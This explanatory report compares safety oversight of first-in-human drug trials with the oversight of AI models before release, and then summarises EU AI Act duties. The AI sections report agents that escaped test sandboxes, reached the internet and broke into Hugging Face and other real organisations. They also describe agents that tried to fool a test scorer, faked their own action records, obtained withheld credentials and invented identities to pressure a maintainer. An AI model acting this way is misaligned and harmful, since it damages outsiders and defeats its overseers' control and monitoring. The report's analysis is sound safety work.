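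The starting dose was 0.1 mg/kg. Sims's calculations show how each method would have judged it.

| Basis for the dose | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harmless dose in monkeys, with a safety factor of 10 | 50 mg/kg × 0.32 ÷ 10 | 1.6 mg/kg |
| Dose the volunteers received (a safety factor of 160) | 50 mg/kg × 0.32 ÷ 160 | 0.1 mg/kg |
| Lowest active concentration in human T cells | 0.1 µg/ml × 2,500 ml ÷ 70 kg | 0.003 to 0.004 mg/kg |
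| Antibody on 10 per cent of receptors | Concentration of about 0.2 nM in 2.5 litres of plasma | About 0.001 mg/kg |

The dose looked very cautious by the first method, at a sixteenth of the permitted maximum and one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated, but it was about 100 times too high by the second. A 70 kg man given 0.1 mg/kg receives 7 mg of antibody, which produces a concentration of 18.7 nM (nanomoles per litre, a measure of the number of molecules in a given volume) in 2.5 litres of plasma. TGN1412 occupied half its receptors at 1.88 nM, so the share occupied at this dose was 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88), or about 91 per cent.

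The Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), an independent inquiry appointed by ministers, reached almost the same answer. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, a later laboratory study, gives the Group's estimate as 86.2 to 90.9 per cent. By that estimate, the first dose of a drug designed to activate the immune system attached to nearly all the available targets. If the trial had started at 0.001 mg/kg and doubled the dose each time, it would have taken seven increases to pass the dose it actually started with.

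Sims made these calculations after the disaster, and they are approximate. The cell experiment used the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had derived TGN1412, and nobody knew how the two compared in strength. But the experiment had been published in 2003, and even if either figure were wrong by several times, the chosen dose would still have been far too high. According to Sims, TeGenero also applied the first method incompletely, because it did not adjust for how strongly the antibody acted in monkeys compared with people. Without that adjustment, the animal result meant little.

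The clinic treated the first man at 8.00 and then another volunteer every ten minutes, including two who received a placebo. The last of the six men given the antibody received it at 9.00. Symptoms began one to two hours after each infusion, so all six had received the antibody by the time the first could be expected to fall ill. Waiting two hours after treating the first man would probably have spared the other five.

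Both reviewing bodies had approved this plan. The Royal Statistical Society found that the MHRA's medical assessor had not questioned the use of healthy volunteers, the gap between infusions or the "appropriate measures" that the protocol promised in case of a cytokine storm. The ethics committee asked about the £2,000 payment, screening for infections and the readability of the information sheet, but not about the plan to treat eight people within two hours. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion. Only one of the three replies dealt directly with the trial's design. That reply, on TeGenero's own headed paper, described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low, though not impossible.

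The MHRA later confirmed that the batch of antibody was properly made and that the clinic had followed the approved protocol. That protocol was unsafe, but MHRA officials thought its design was fairly typical, which suggests that other first-in-human trials had used similarly risky designs with drugs that happened to be less dangerous.

### What changed after 2006

The Expert Scientific Group's final report, published in December 2006, concluded that TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies had failed to predict a safe human dose "even though current regulatory requirements were met". Science Business's *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* quotes this conclusion and describes how researchers at Britain's institute for biological standards spent six months finding a way to reproduce the reaction in human cells. Such a test could detect the risk from a similar antibody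 before anyone received it.

The Group made 22 recommendations. According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, it advised that in similar trials one person should receive the first dose, and no one else should be dosed until a reaction has had time to develop. It also suggested using patients instead of healthy volunteers in some trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials, regulators were to take independent expert advice before approving high-risk trials, and companies should share information about unpublished trials and adverse reactions. Otherwise, a company may repeat an experiment that has already injured someone in another company's trial.

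From 1 May 2006, the MHRA would not authorise a first trial of any monoclonal antibody, or of any other drug that acted on the immune system in a new way, until the Commission on Human Medicines had given an opinion on the risk of another cytokine storm. It applied this requirement even to trials it had already approved, if they had not yet begun. Six first-in-human trials were approved or awaiting a decision at the time, and all six sponsors agreed to wait. This practice continues today as the outside expert review required for some high-risk trials. In 2007, a European Medicines Agency guideline on first-in-human trials brought the MABEL method into routine use for high-risk drugs.

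The Royal Statistical Society wanted the MHRA and the sponsor to separately rate the risk of every proposed dose, and to rule out healthy volunteers wherever the rating was high. It also thought that if a cytokine storm was even a remote possibility, the trial should take place in a hospital with full intensive care. The men at Northwick Park were next door to such a hospital, but they reached critical care only 12 to 16 hours after their infusions.

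### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

Ten years later a volunteer died in a trial whose starting dose had been safe. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, as a possible treatment for pain and other conditions. It blocks an enzyme called FAAH. The French medicines agency authorised the trial in 2015, and the contract research company Biotrial ran it at its clinic in Rennes.

The doses rose in steps, as they should. Volunteers first took single doses of 0.25 mg to 100 mg. Successive groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg a day for ten days. By the end of 2015, 84 people had taken the compound without a serious reaction.

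On 6 January 2016 six men began taking 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the evening of the fifth day and went to hospital. The next morning the clinic gave the other five their sixth dose before it stopped the trial. The first man to fall ill died on 17 January. The other five also went into hospital, four of them with neurological symptoms.

The earlier results were less reassuring than they looked, because nobody had taken so much of the compound so quickly. The man who died had taken 250 mg in five days, while the most anyone in an earlier group had taken was 200 mg over ten days. The French agency's expert committee found that the fatal dose was far larger than needed to block the enzyme. It also criticised the jump from 20 mg to 50 mg, because the previous steps had only doubled the daily dose. French health inspectors criticised Biotrial for continuing the next morning without checking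 on the sick man, and for not telling the other volunteers what had happened to him. Biotrial did not inform the medicines agency until 14 January.

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in response, with effect from February 2018, when the UK was still in the European Union. The 2007 guideline had concentrated on the first dose. The revision also covers later increases, repeated dosing and protocols that combine several stages in one trial. Under the revision, sponsors should justify a maximum dose in advance, review each group's results before moving to the next and define their stopping rules. Researchers should also not keep raising the dose in healthy volunteers to find the most that people can tolerate.

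Prior approval failed differently in each case. TGN1412's reviewers could have calculated how many receptors it would occupy and asked why the infusions were ten minutes apart. A better review would probably have prevented most of the harm. In Rennes, no reviewer in 2015 could have known that 50 mg a day would be lethal when 20 mg was not. Reviewers could have insisted on a lower maximum dose or smaller steps, and on a rule that nobody takes another dose while doctors are still finding out why a volunteer is in hospital. But someone at the clinic would still have had to apply that rule on the morning of 11 January. Because the value of an approval depends on the decisions people make once the trial is running, the law also regulates what happens after the first dose.

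### How often phase 1 trials cause serious harm

Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare, although the available British counts are old. Commercial and academic phase 1 units set up a voluntary body to regulate themselves after healthy volunteers died in studies in Dublin and Cardiff. The body recorded 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers between 1992 and 2000, or about one per 480 people. Serious adverse events include deaths and hospital admissions from any cause, so the drugs may have caused far fewer.

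The Royal Statistical Society found these figures hard to use because they did not separate people on the drug from those on a placebo, or first doses from later ones. They also did not show the risk per trial. The Society estimated that if most trials had between 10 and 40 volunteers and stopped after the first serious event, such an event might have occurred in 2 to 8 per cent of them.

Its information request produced better data on fewer trials. Of 55 first-in-human trials of chemical compounds, four had led to serious, unexpected reactions that the drug was suspected of causing. All four involved cancer patients and were designed to raise the dose until it became toxic. Of 32 trials of biological medicines, such as antibodies, two had led to such reactions, the TGN1412 trial and one in patients with cystic fibrosis. The TGN1412 trial was therefore the only one of the 49 trials in healthy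 volunteers with such a reaction.

Only 17 of those 49 trials tested a biological medicine, which is too few to show that such trials were safe. If one in six injured people, a run of 16 would still pass without incident about 5 per cent of the time. The reassurances that followed the disaster relied mainly on trials of chemical compounds, which had a much longer record. The MHRA could not easily supply better evidence because its databases of trial designs and serious reactions had no common identifiers. It first refused the Society's request on grounds of cost, and until June 2006 it did not mark which phase 1 trials were the first in humans.

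### Reporting harm

During a trial, information about harm passes from the clinic to the sponsor and then to the MHRA. An investigator who learns of a serious adverse event must normally tell the sponsor immediately, and never more than 24 hours later. An event is serious if it causes death, a threat to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or a birth defect. Seriousness depends on these outcomes, not on how severe the symptoms are, so a terrible headache that passes at home does not count.

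The sponsor must report an event to the MHRA if it is serious, if there is a reasonable possibility that the trial medicine caused it, and if it is unexpected. *Clinical trials for medicines* gives these deadlines:

| What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Unexpected serious reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 days after the sponsor learns of it, with 8 more days for further details |
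| Any other unexpected serious reaction | 15 days |
| Serious breach of the protocol or of good clinical practice | 7 days |
| Annual safety report on the medicine | 60 days after the reporting year ends |

The time limit for reporting starts when someone sends the sponsor the information, not when its staff read it. The sponsor cannot overrule an investigator who thinks the medicine caused the harm. If the two disagree, the report must include both opinions. When the sponsor doesn't know whether the volunteer had the medicine or a placebo, it finds out for that person alone, so the rest of the trial stays blind.

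A reaction counts as unexpected unless it is on the approved list of expected reactions in the investigator's brochure. That list normally includes only reactions that the medicine has already caused more than once, not those that scientists have only predicted from how it works. TeGenero had foreseen that its drug might cause a cytokine storm, but under the current guidance the company would still have to report one as unexpected. In a first-in-human trial the list is usually empty, so every serious reaction that may be due to the medicine goes to the MHRA. Deaths almost always count as unexpected, even if the medicine has caused deaths before.

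The sponsor must also report unexpected serious reactions from foreign trials of the same medicine run by itself or by companies in the same group. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* added a duty to keep detailed records of serious events in these trials, evaluate them and act to reduce the risks they reveal. The amendments also let a protocol replace the 7-day and 15-day deadlines with a different timetable for particular reactions. This could reduce paperwork when patients are so ill that such events are common, but it makes the initial review of the protocol more important.

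According to the Health Research Authority, these reports have gone only to the MHRA since 28 April 2026. The MHRA contacts the ethics committee if it sees an ethical problem, so the committee that judged the risks acceptable may not hear directly about evidence that it underestimated them.

A seven-day deadline is useful for noticing a pattern across several hospitals or protecting people in another trial of the same drug, but it is far too slow to protect the other volunteers in the same room. Their safety depends on the clinic's staff, who need the authority to stop the trial without asking anyone.

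### Stopping a trial

Regulation 30 of the 2004 Regulations allows the sponsor and the investigator to take urgent measures to protect participants from an immediate hazard, even if these depart from the approved protocol. The sponsor should then telephone the MHRA, ideally within 24 hours and no later than three days afterwards, and must send written notice to both the MHRA and the ethics committee within seven days (previously three). DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* explains that the sponsor can use the extra time to gather data for the regulator because the participants are already protected. If the MHRA agrees that the measure was urgent, the sponsor applies for a modification that covers it, normally within two weeks of first contacting the agency.

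The authorities approve a stopping rule along with the rest of the protocol, so if the results meet the rule, the trial stops without the sponsor having to apply for a modification. To restart it, the sponsor needs approval and must explain what went wrong, provide evidence that the trial can safely continue, and update its assessment of the risks and benefits. This prevents a company with money and months of work at stake from deciding alone that the warning was a false alarm.

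A sponsor may also halt a trial for a safety reason that the protocol did not foresee. It must apply for a modification within 15 days of the halt, unless it has already reported the halt as an urgent measure, and it needs another approval to resume. A brief pause while the sponsor finds out whether a halt is necessary requires neither notice nor permission to restart. The MHRA therefore tells sponsors in its guidance to investigate without delay, and to distinguish clearly in the protocol between results that trigger a pause and those that trigger a halt.

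MHRA inspectors check whether sponsors and clinics are following these rules. They can compare a clinic's records with the approved protocol. Since April 2026, sponsors have had to keep a trial's main file for 25 years instead of five. Sponsors must report serious breaches, but contractors who discover one may go directly to the MHRA if the sponsor disagrees or is responsible for it. In 2008 the MHRA introduced a voluntary accreditation scheme for phase 1 clinics, with inspections that cover their arrangements for medical emergencies. Inspections are good at finding departures from a protocol, but they would have found little wrong at Northwick Park, because the clinic followed its protocol.

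The MHRA can also stop a trial against the sponsor's wishes. Regulation 31 of the 2004 Regulations allows this if the agency has objective grounds for thinking that the trial no longer meets the conditions of its approval, or if it has information "raising doubts about the safety or scientific validity of the trial". The MHRA does not have to prove that the medicine has injured anyone. It can suspend a trial until the sponsor meets certain conditions, or end it permanently. The order can cover the whole trial or a single location and, since April 2026, just part of a trial, such as the group on the highest dose.

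The MHRA must normally give a week's warning before halting a trial and consider any reply. If participants appear to be at imminent risk, it can act at once, as it did with TGN1412, whose trial it suspended the day after the infusions. The sponsor or investigator can challenge the order before an expert committee, as with a refusal of authorisation, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

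## How AI models are used before release and what harm has followed

The staff of a phase 1 clinic know who has taken the drug, how much and since when. The equivalent facts about an unreleased AI model are who can use it, for how long and with which safeguards running. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that scan requests and answers and block the worst of them. Developers also limit which computers and networks a model can reach, and monitor what it does there. The public normally gets a model with these protections in place, but developers often switch some of them off before release.

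### Evaluation with safeguards switched off

Evaluators learn little about the most a model can do from a refusal, because somebody may later find wording that gets round it. To measure that limit, they disable the classifiers, and for some tests they use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, describes using a helpful-only version to test whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons.

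The people with access to a model before release are usually the developer's own researchers, contractors who build and run tests, and staff of government bodies such as AISI. Even a small group can start many copies of the model at once, and some copies work for days. In the July 2026 tests described below, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which produce more activity than anyone can read as it happens.

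Cyber evaluations are particularly dangerous because testers instruct the model to break into something. If the test environment has a gap, or the testers have connected it to the internet, the model may break into a computer belonging to someone not involved in the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in which an agent typically has to attack software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block such work in its products. The two models involved in what followed were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to persist at difficult tasks and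 to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model.

OpenAI had several warnings, according to its technical report on the incident. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were exchanging messages in the same way, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 26 June agents had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal services, and they kept using them until the service collapsed under the load on 4 July. Responders discovered the break-in on 5 July, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

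OpenAI had far more evidence when it restarted the tests than it had on 27 June, ten days earlier, although the earlier decision has attracted the most attention. By the restart, it knew that agents had taken over an internal system, and it had repaired the weaknesses it had found. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, even though one team had noticed it in May and another in June. OpenAI did not need anyone's approval to resume. If it had needed approval, as the sponsor of a halted trial does, someone might have put the teams' observations together.

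On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several of its internal systems.

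Hugging Face noticed the incident first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's infrastructure and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

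OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identifies this delay as one of the main revelations. The delay was avoidable, because OpenAI already had programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

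Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised its users to replace theirs. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Rescana (2026), a cyber-risk company, cites Hugging Face's later timeline in reporting that the customer content affected was limited to five datasets connected with security benchmarks, plus operational metadata. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered during the attack. None of these companies or account holders had agreed to take part in a test.

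OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. It also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles a stopping rule in a trial protocol, though OpenAI wrote it and can change it. In August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

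### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

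The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about a test's automated scorer, although early press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact with one another. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and most of their later work went into finding out how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the whole operation could not have improved their scores.

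Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer reading the test plan in advance, as an ethics committee reads a protocol, could have looked for this fault and might have asked what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task and several days to work on it.

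Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, then joined in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, although a few declined. Transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did, and the investigators also found faked records of agents' actions in at least 96 of about 1,300. The fakes they found were all small, obvious trials of the technique, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

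OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It also supplied the data and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the account of the decision on 27 June comes from OpenAI alone. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They could not rule out that the model, one of the two under investigation, had misled them.

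### A model that was never for sale

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that the second model was planned for release. A week later, it added that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

A release permission would therefore not have covered the model that did most of the damage, and no regulator would have had a reason to ask about its training, its tests or the staff on call on 27 June. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed permission, but only for the version that customers use. OpenAI was testing the model without the product's classifiers, and the terms of a release permission would not normally govern how a company runs its own experiments.

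### Other tests that reached real people

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cyber evaluations. It stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment, which left the models connected to the internet.

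IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes the three cases. In the worst, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it in the hour before it disappeared. In the third, an internal research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had detected anything. The earliest cases dated from April, so an intrusion could go unnoticed for about three months.

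AISI also had an incident in the same week. According to its *Incident Report*, researchers were comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them. They ran the test 122 times with seven models, with the developers' classifiers off. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and staff ended every run within about an hour.

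AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

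AISI is cautious about what caused this. Some instructions were wrong and implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI cannot say how far the agents' reasoning treated the people they contacted as part of a simulation. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even with correct instructions.

The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had publicly disclosed that its agents had attacked a real company during a cyber test. AISI was still running one of the same models with its classifiers off and with open internet access. It later wrote that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI made this mistake despite its expertise and good intentions, and it had no outside body to check its plans.

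### Internal deployment and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers cannot seal off a model in internal deployment as they would in a test, because it would be of little use without the access employees give it to code, files and other tools. The model usually keeps its safety training, and the developer may monitor it. Internal deployment also has no natural end date.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its ability to attack software.

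Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as the results of tests during training looked good enough. This time it was worried enough to let only a small testing group use the model in its internal agent tools for the first 24 hours, while staff ran about a dozen sets of checks. They found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic's research leaders then approved wider use, so the company in effect gave itself permission to test.

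The check missed the worst problems. Anthropic later reported "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. One version published an employee's technical material on a public web page against their wishes. When a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down every other user's similar jobs, despite a warning to take care. Several times the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When told in a test to escape from a secured computer, it succeeded and then, unprompted, posted details of its method on obscure but public websites.

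Most of the harm fell on Anthropic, which lost time and some confidential material. The company admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them. It says that the worst behaviour was rare enough to show up only in a large number of long sessions, and that a small group could not reproduce the variety of work the whole staff would give the model. Small medicine trials have similar limits, but testing in medicine expands gradually, whereas Anthropic went from a small test group to widespread use in one step.

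Developers' reliance on their own models is harder to measure, but Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of the scale. The company found clear cases of early versions hiding what they had done, at a rate below one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Even a single case at that rate implies more than a million transcripts, apparently within a few weeks. Anthropic also says staff often gave Mythos Preview more freedom than its predecessors and checked on it less often, because it was more reliable.

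Other developers use agents in similar ways. The evaluator METR studied agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a month in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the agents did "significant engineering work". It concludes that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

### Red-teamers and pilot users

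Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyber attacks, weapons and manipulation. In one set of tests, it became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks from start to finish without human help. Anyone with access could have misused that ability or let others get hold of it.

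Tests on biological weapons carry a different risk, which is that a participant could learn how to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using a helpful-only version of a model, so that it could judge how much the model helped. Every plan had critical flaws, but such experiments become more dangerous as models improve. A workable plan would be the most alarming result for a regulator and also the most dangerous one for the public.

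Anthropic also shared early versions of Mythos Preview with a few outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents. From 7 April it offered the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cyber security. These partners had fewer safeguards than ordinary customers would have, as classifiers monitored their work but did not block anything, because defenders need to study attacks. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse, but left each of them to decide where that was.

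A pilot also depends on only the selected users having access. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, but VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders got into it through another company's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. Tom's Hardware (2026) traces the reported access to a chain of security failures at outside suppliers.

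### Two earlier warnings

In January 2025, well before these events, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers and governments were wrong to centre safety policies on testing a model just before its public release. That approach suits products whose main danger is to the customer, METR argued, but a powerful model can endanger outsiders while its developer still keeps it private. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue aims that nobody intended.

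METR still thought tests before public release were probably necessary. It wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at least before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure and monitor their models during development and tell the public more about unreleased models. It gave the clinical trial as one example of the conventional approach of testing before release, although a trial itself needs permission to begin.

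The events of 2026 support METR's central claim. Unreleased models harmed people outside the companies that made them, and tests before release would have come too late to prevent it. The evidence for the individual risks METR describes is uneven. The published accounts of these incidents describe agents going beyond their instructions, which is METR's third danger, but not an employee misusing a model. The closest case to theft is the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, in which outsiders used the model but are not known to have copied it.

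METR's remedy, earlier tests for dangerous capabilities, also proved more hazardous than METR had suggested. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during such tests. The tests were still worth running, because without them nobody would know what the models could do.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that the most advanced systems will always be deployed internally first, within the companies that build them, where hardly any rules apply. It described two ways this could end badly. In one, a company sets a model with hidden aims to work on AI research, and the model passes those aims on to its successors while progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise. In the other, a company uses its private lead to gain power, and no government notices until it is too late to respond.

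Neither has happened on the evidence so far. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, although it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It attributed the incidents to reckless shortcuts the model took on tasks users had set, not to a hidden goal. Wijk and colleagues likewise found agents trying to pass a test.

Apollo's premise about secrecy has proved more accurate than its scenarios. The public knows about OpenAI's research model because its agents attacked a company that noticed and said so. If they had attacked one of the organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's models, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, and outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

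### How often this happens and how bad it could be

Developers and evaluators have published a few rates, but these count different things.

| Setting | What was counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test, all seven models | Runs with unauthorised action against outsiders | 10 of 122 |
| The same test, Claude Mythos 5 only | The same | 9 of 43 |
| Mythos Preview in training | Attempts to get round network restrictions | About 1 in 2,000 training episodes |
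| Mythos Preview in training | Successful attempts | About 1 in 10,000 training episodes |
| Early versions of Mythos Preview in internal use | Attempts to get round restrictions to complete a task | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses |

AISI recorded incidents in one in five runs of Claude Mythos 5, but most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. That agent left instructions and accounts on the internet, which later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and another 43 runs might produce no incidents or many more. The runs also involved attack tasks, faulty instructions and missing safeguards, so they provide almost no information about how the same model behaves on ordinary tasks such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

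Anthropic's rates look tiny by comparison, partly because a single run can contain thousands of responses. But Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training episodes, so a success rate of one in 10,000 means dozens of cases in which the model reached the internet without permission. As far as the company could see, the model did so each time to take a shortcut on its task.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. This list cannot provide a rate, because nobody has counted the occasions on which agents behaved as intended. It will also grow as companies look harder. Anthropic found its three incidents only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check, and Axios reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in the following weeks. The true number is probably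 higher than the published one, but nobody knows by how much.

No one is known to have been physically injured in any of these cases. The losses were data, credentials and time spent on repairs, so the harm was far less serious than at Northwick Park or Rennes. But OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the three independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that "might be the last one we get". The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

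After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. On this kind of task, a single run in the stripped-down test setting can therefore be as risky as a hundred runs in the form the public would use after release.

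## What existing AI law requires before release

AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly let developers decide when to start testing a frontier model or using it internally. Some of these laws require developers to tell the authorities about internal use, usually in a summary they write themselves, or to report serious incidents. The EU also has a testing permission that requires official approval and informed consent, but it covers products such as recruitment software rather than frontier models.

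### What the EU exempts

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so British and American developers with European customers must comply. *Article 2* exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, this includes evaluations and red-teaming of an unreleased model. Other European law, including data protection law, still applies to these activities.

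A separate exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI's research model might seem to qualify, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the exemption more narrowly and think it protects work such as training a model to misbehave in order to study it, but not the use of AI to speed up commercial development. The explanatory text of the EU AI Act supports their reading, because it keeps any other AI system used to carry out research subject to the Act.

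The Act is less clear about internal deployment. It defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use of a system in the Union for its intended purpose, which suggests that internal deployment ends the exemption for testing. However, Article 2 applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two provisions through recital 97, part of the explanatory text, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal deployment normally involves connecting the model to company tools, so most internal deployment would count.

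This interpretation is plausible but untested. It also has a geographical limit, because an engineer who uses an unreleased model in San Francisco is not using it in the EU. Article 2 covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but a developer could argue that code written for its own American servers is not used there.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before its release, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

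Developers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The code covers more of the period before release than the Act's wording might suggest. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. They must update their assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. But each company decides what counts as material and sets its own standard for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper worry that developers will treat their own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

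Regulators also receive less detail about a model that stays inside the company. They mainly get the developer's general safety framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description" of the developer's processes. When a developer places a model on the market, it must give regulators a detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results.

Incident reports are more specific. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives these deadlines:

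- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

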